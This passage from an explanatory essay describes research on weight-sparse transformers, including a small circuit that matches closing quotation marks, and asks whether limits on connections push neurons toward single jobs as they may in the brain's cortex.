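Engineers can also test whether wiring affects specialisation by removing most of a transformer's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. At that rate, a neuron in Llama would keep about four of the 4,096 weights in each of its input lists.

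The researchers then looked for the smallest set of components that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One MLP neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The whole circuit has nine connections.

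On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The models failed at a task when the researchers fixed the components of its circuit at their average activity, but still did the task when they fixed everything else. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding from neurons to connections. Many of the remaining weights had a recognisable purpose on their own, which was much rarer in an ordinary model.

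This is the best evidence that physical wiring influences how a network represents things. A neuron with few connections can't easily contribute to many unrelated patterns, which favours giving it one job. Brains are also under pressure to limit connections, since fibres take up space and use energy. The theory that saving energy favours dedicated neurons could therefore apply to wiring as well as spikes.

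The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of wiring, because Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. Some neurons remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody has tested the effect in a large language model.

Cortical wiring is also sparse in a different way. The four main components of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, about ten each, while a cortical cell has thousands of synapses. A cell can contact under 2% of its neighbours and still receive enough different inputs to respond to many unrelated things. If specialisation depends on the number of inputs rather than the share of possible partners, the result may not apply to the cortex. Researchers could test this by training much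 wider models in which each neuron keeps thousands of inputs but connects to only 1% or 2% of the available units.
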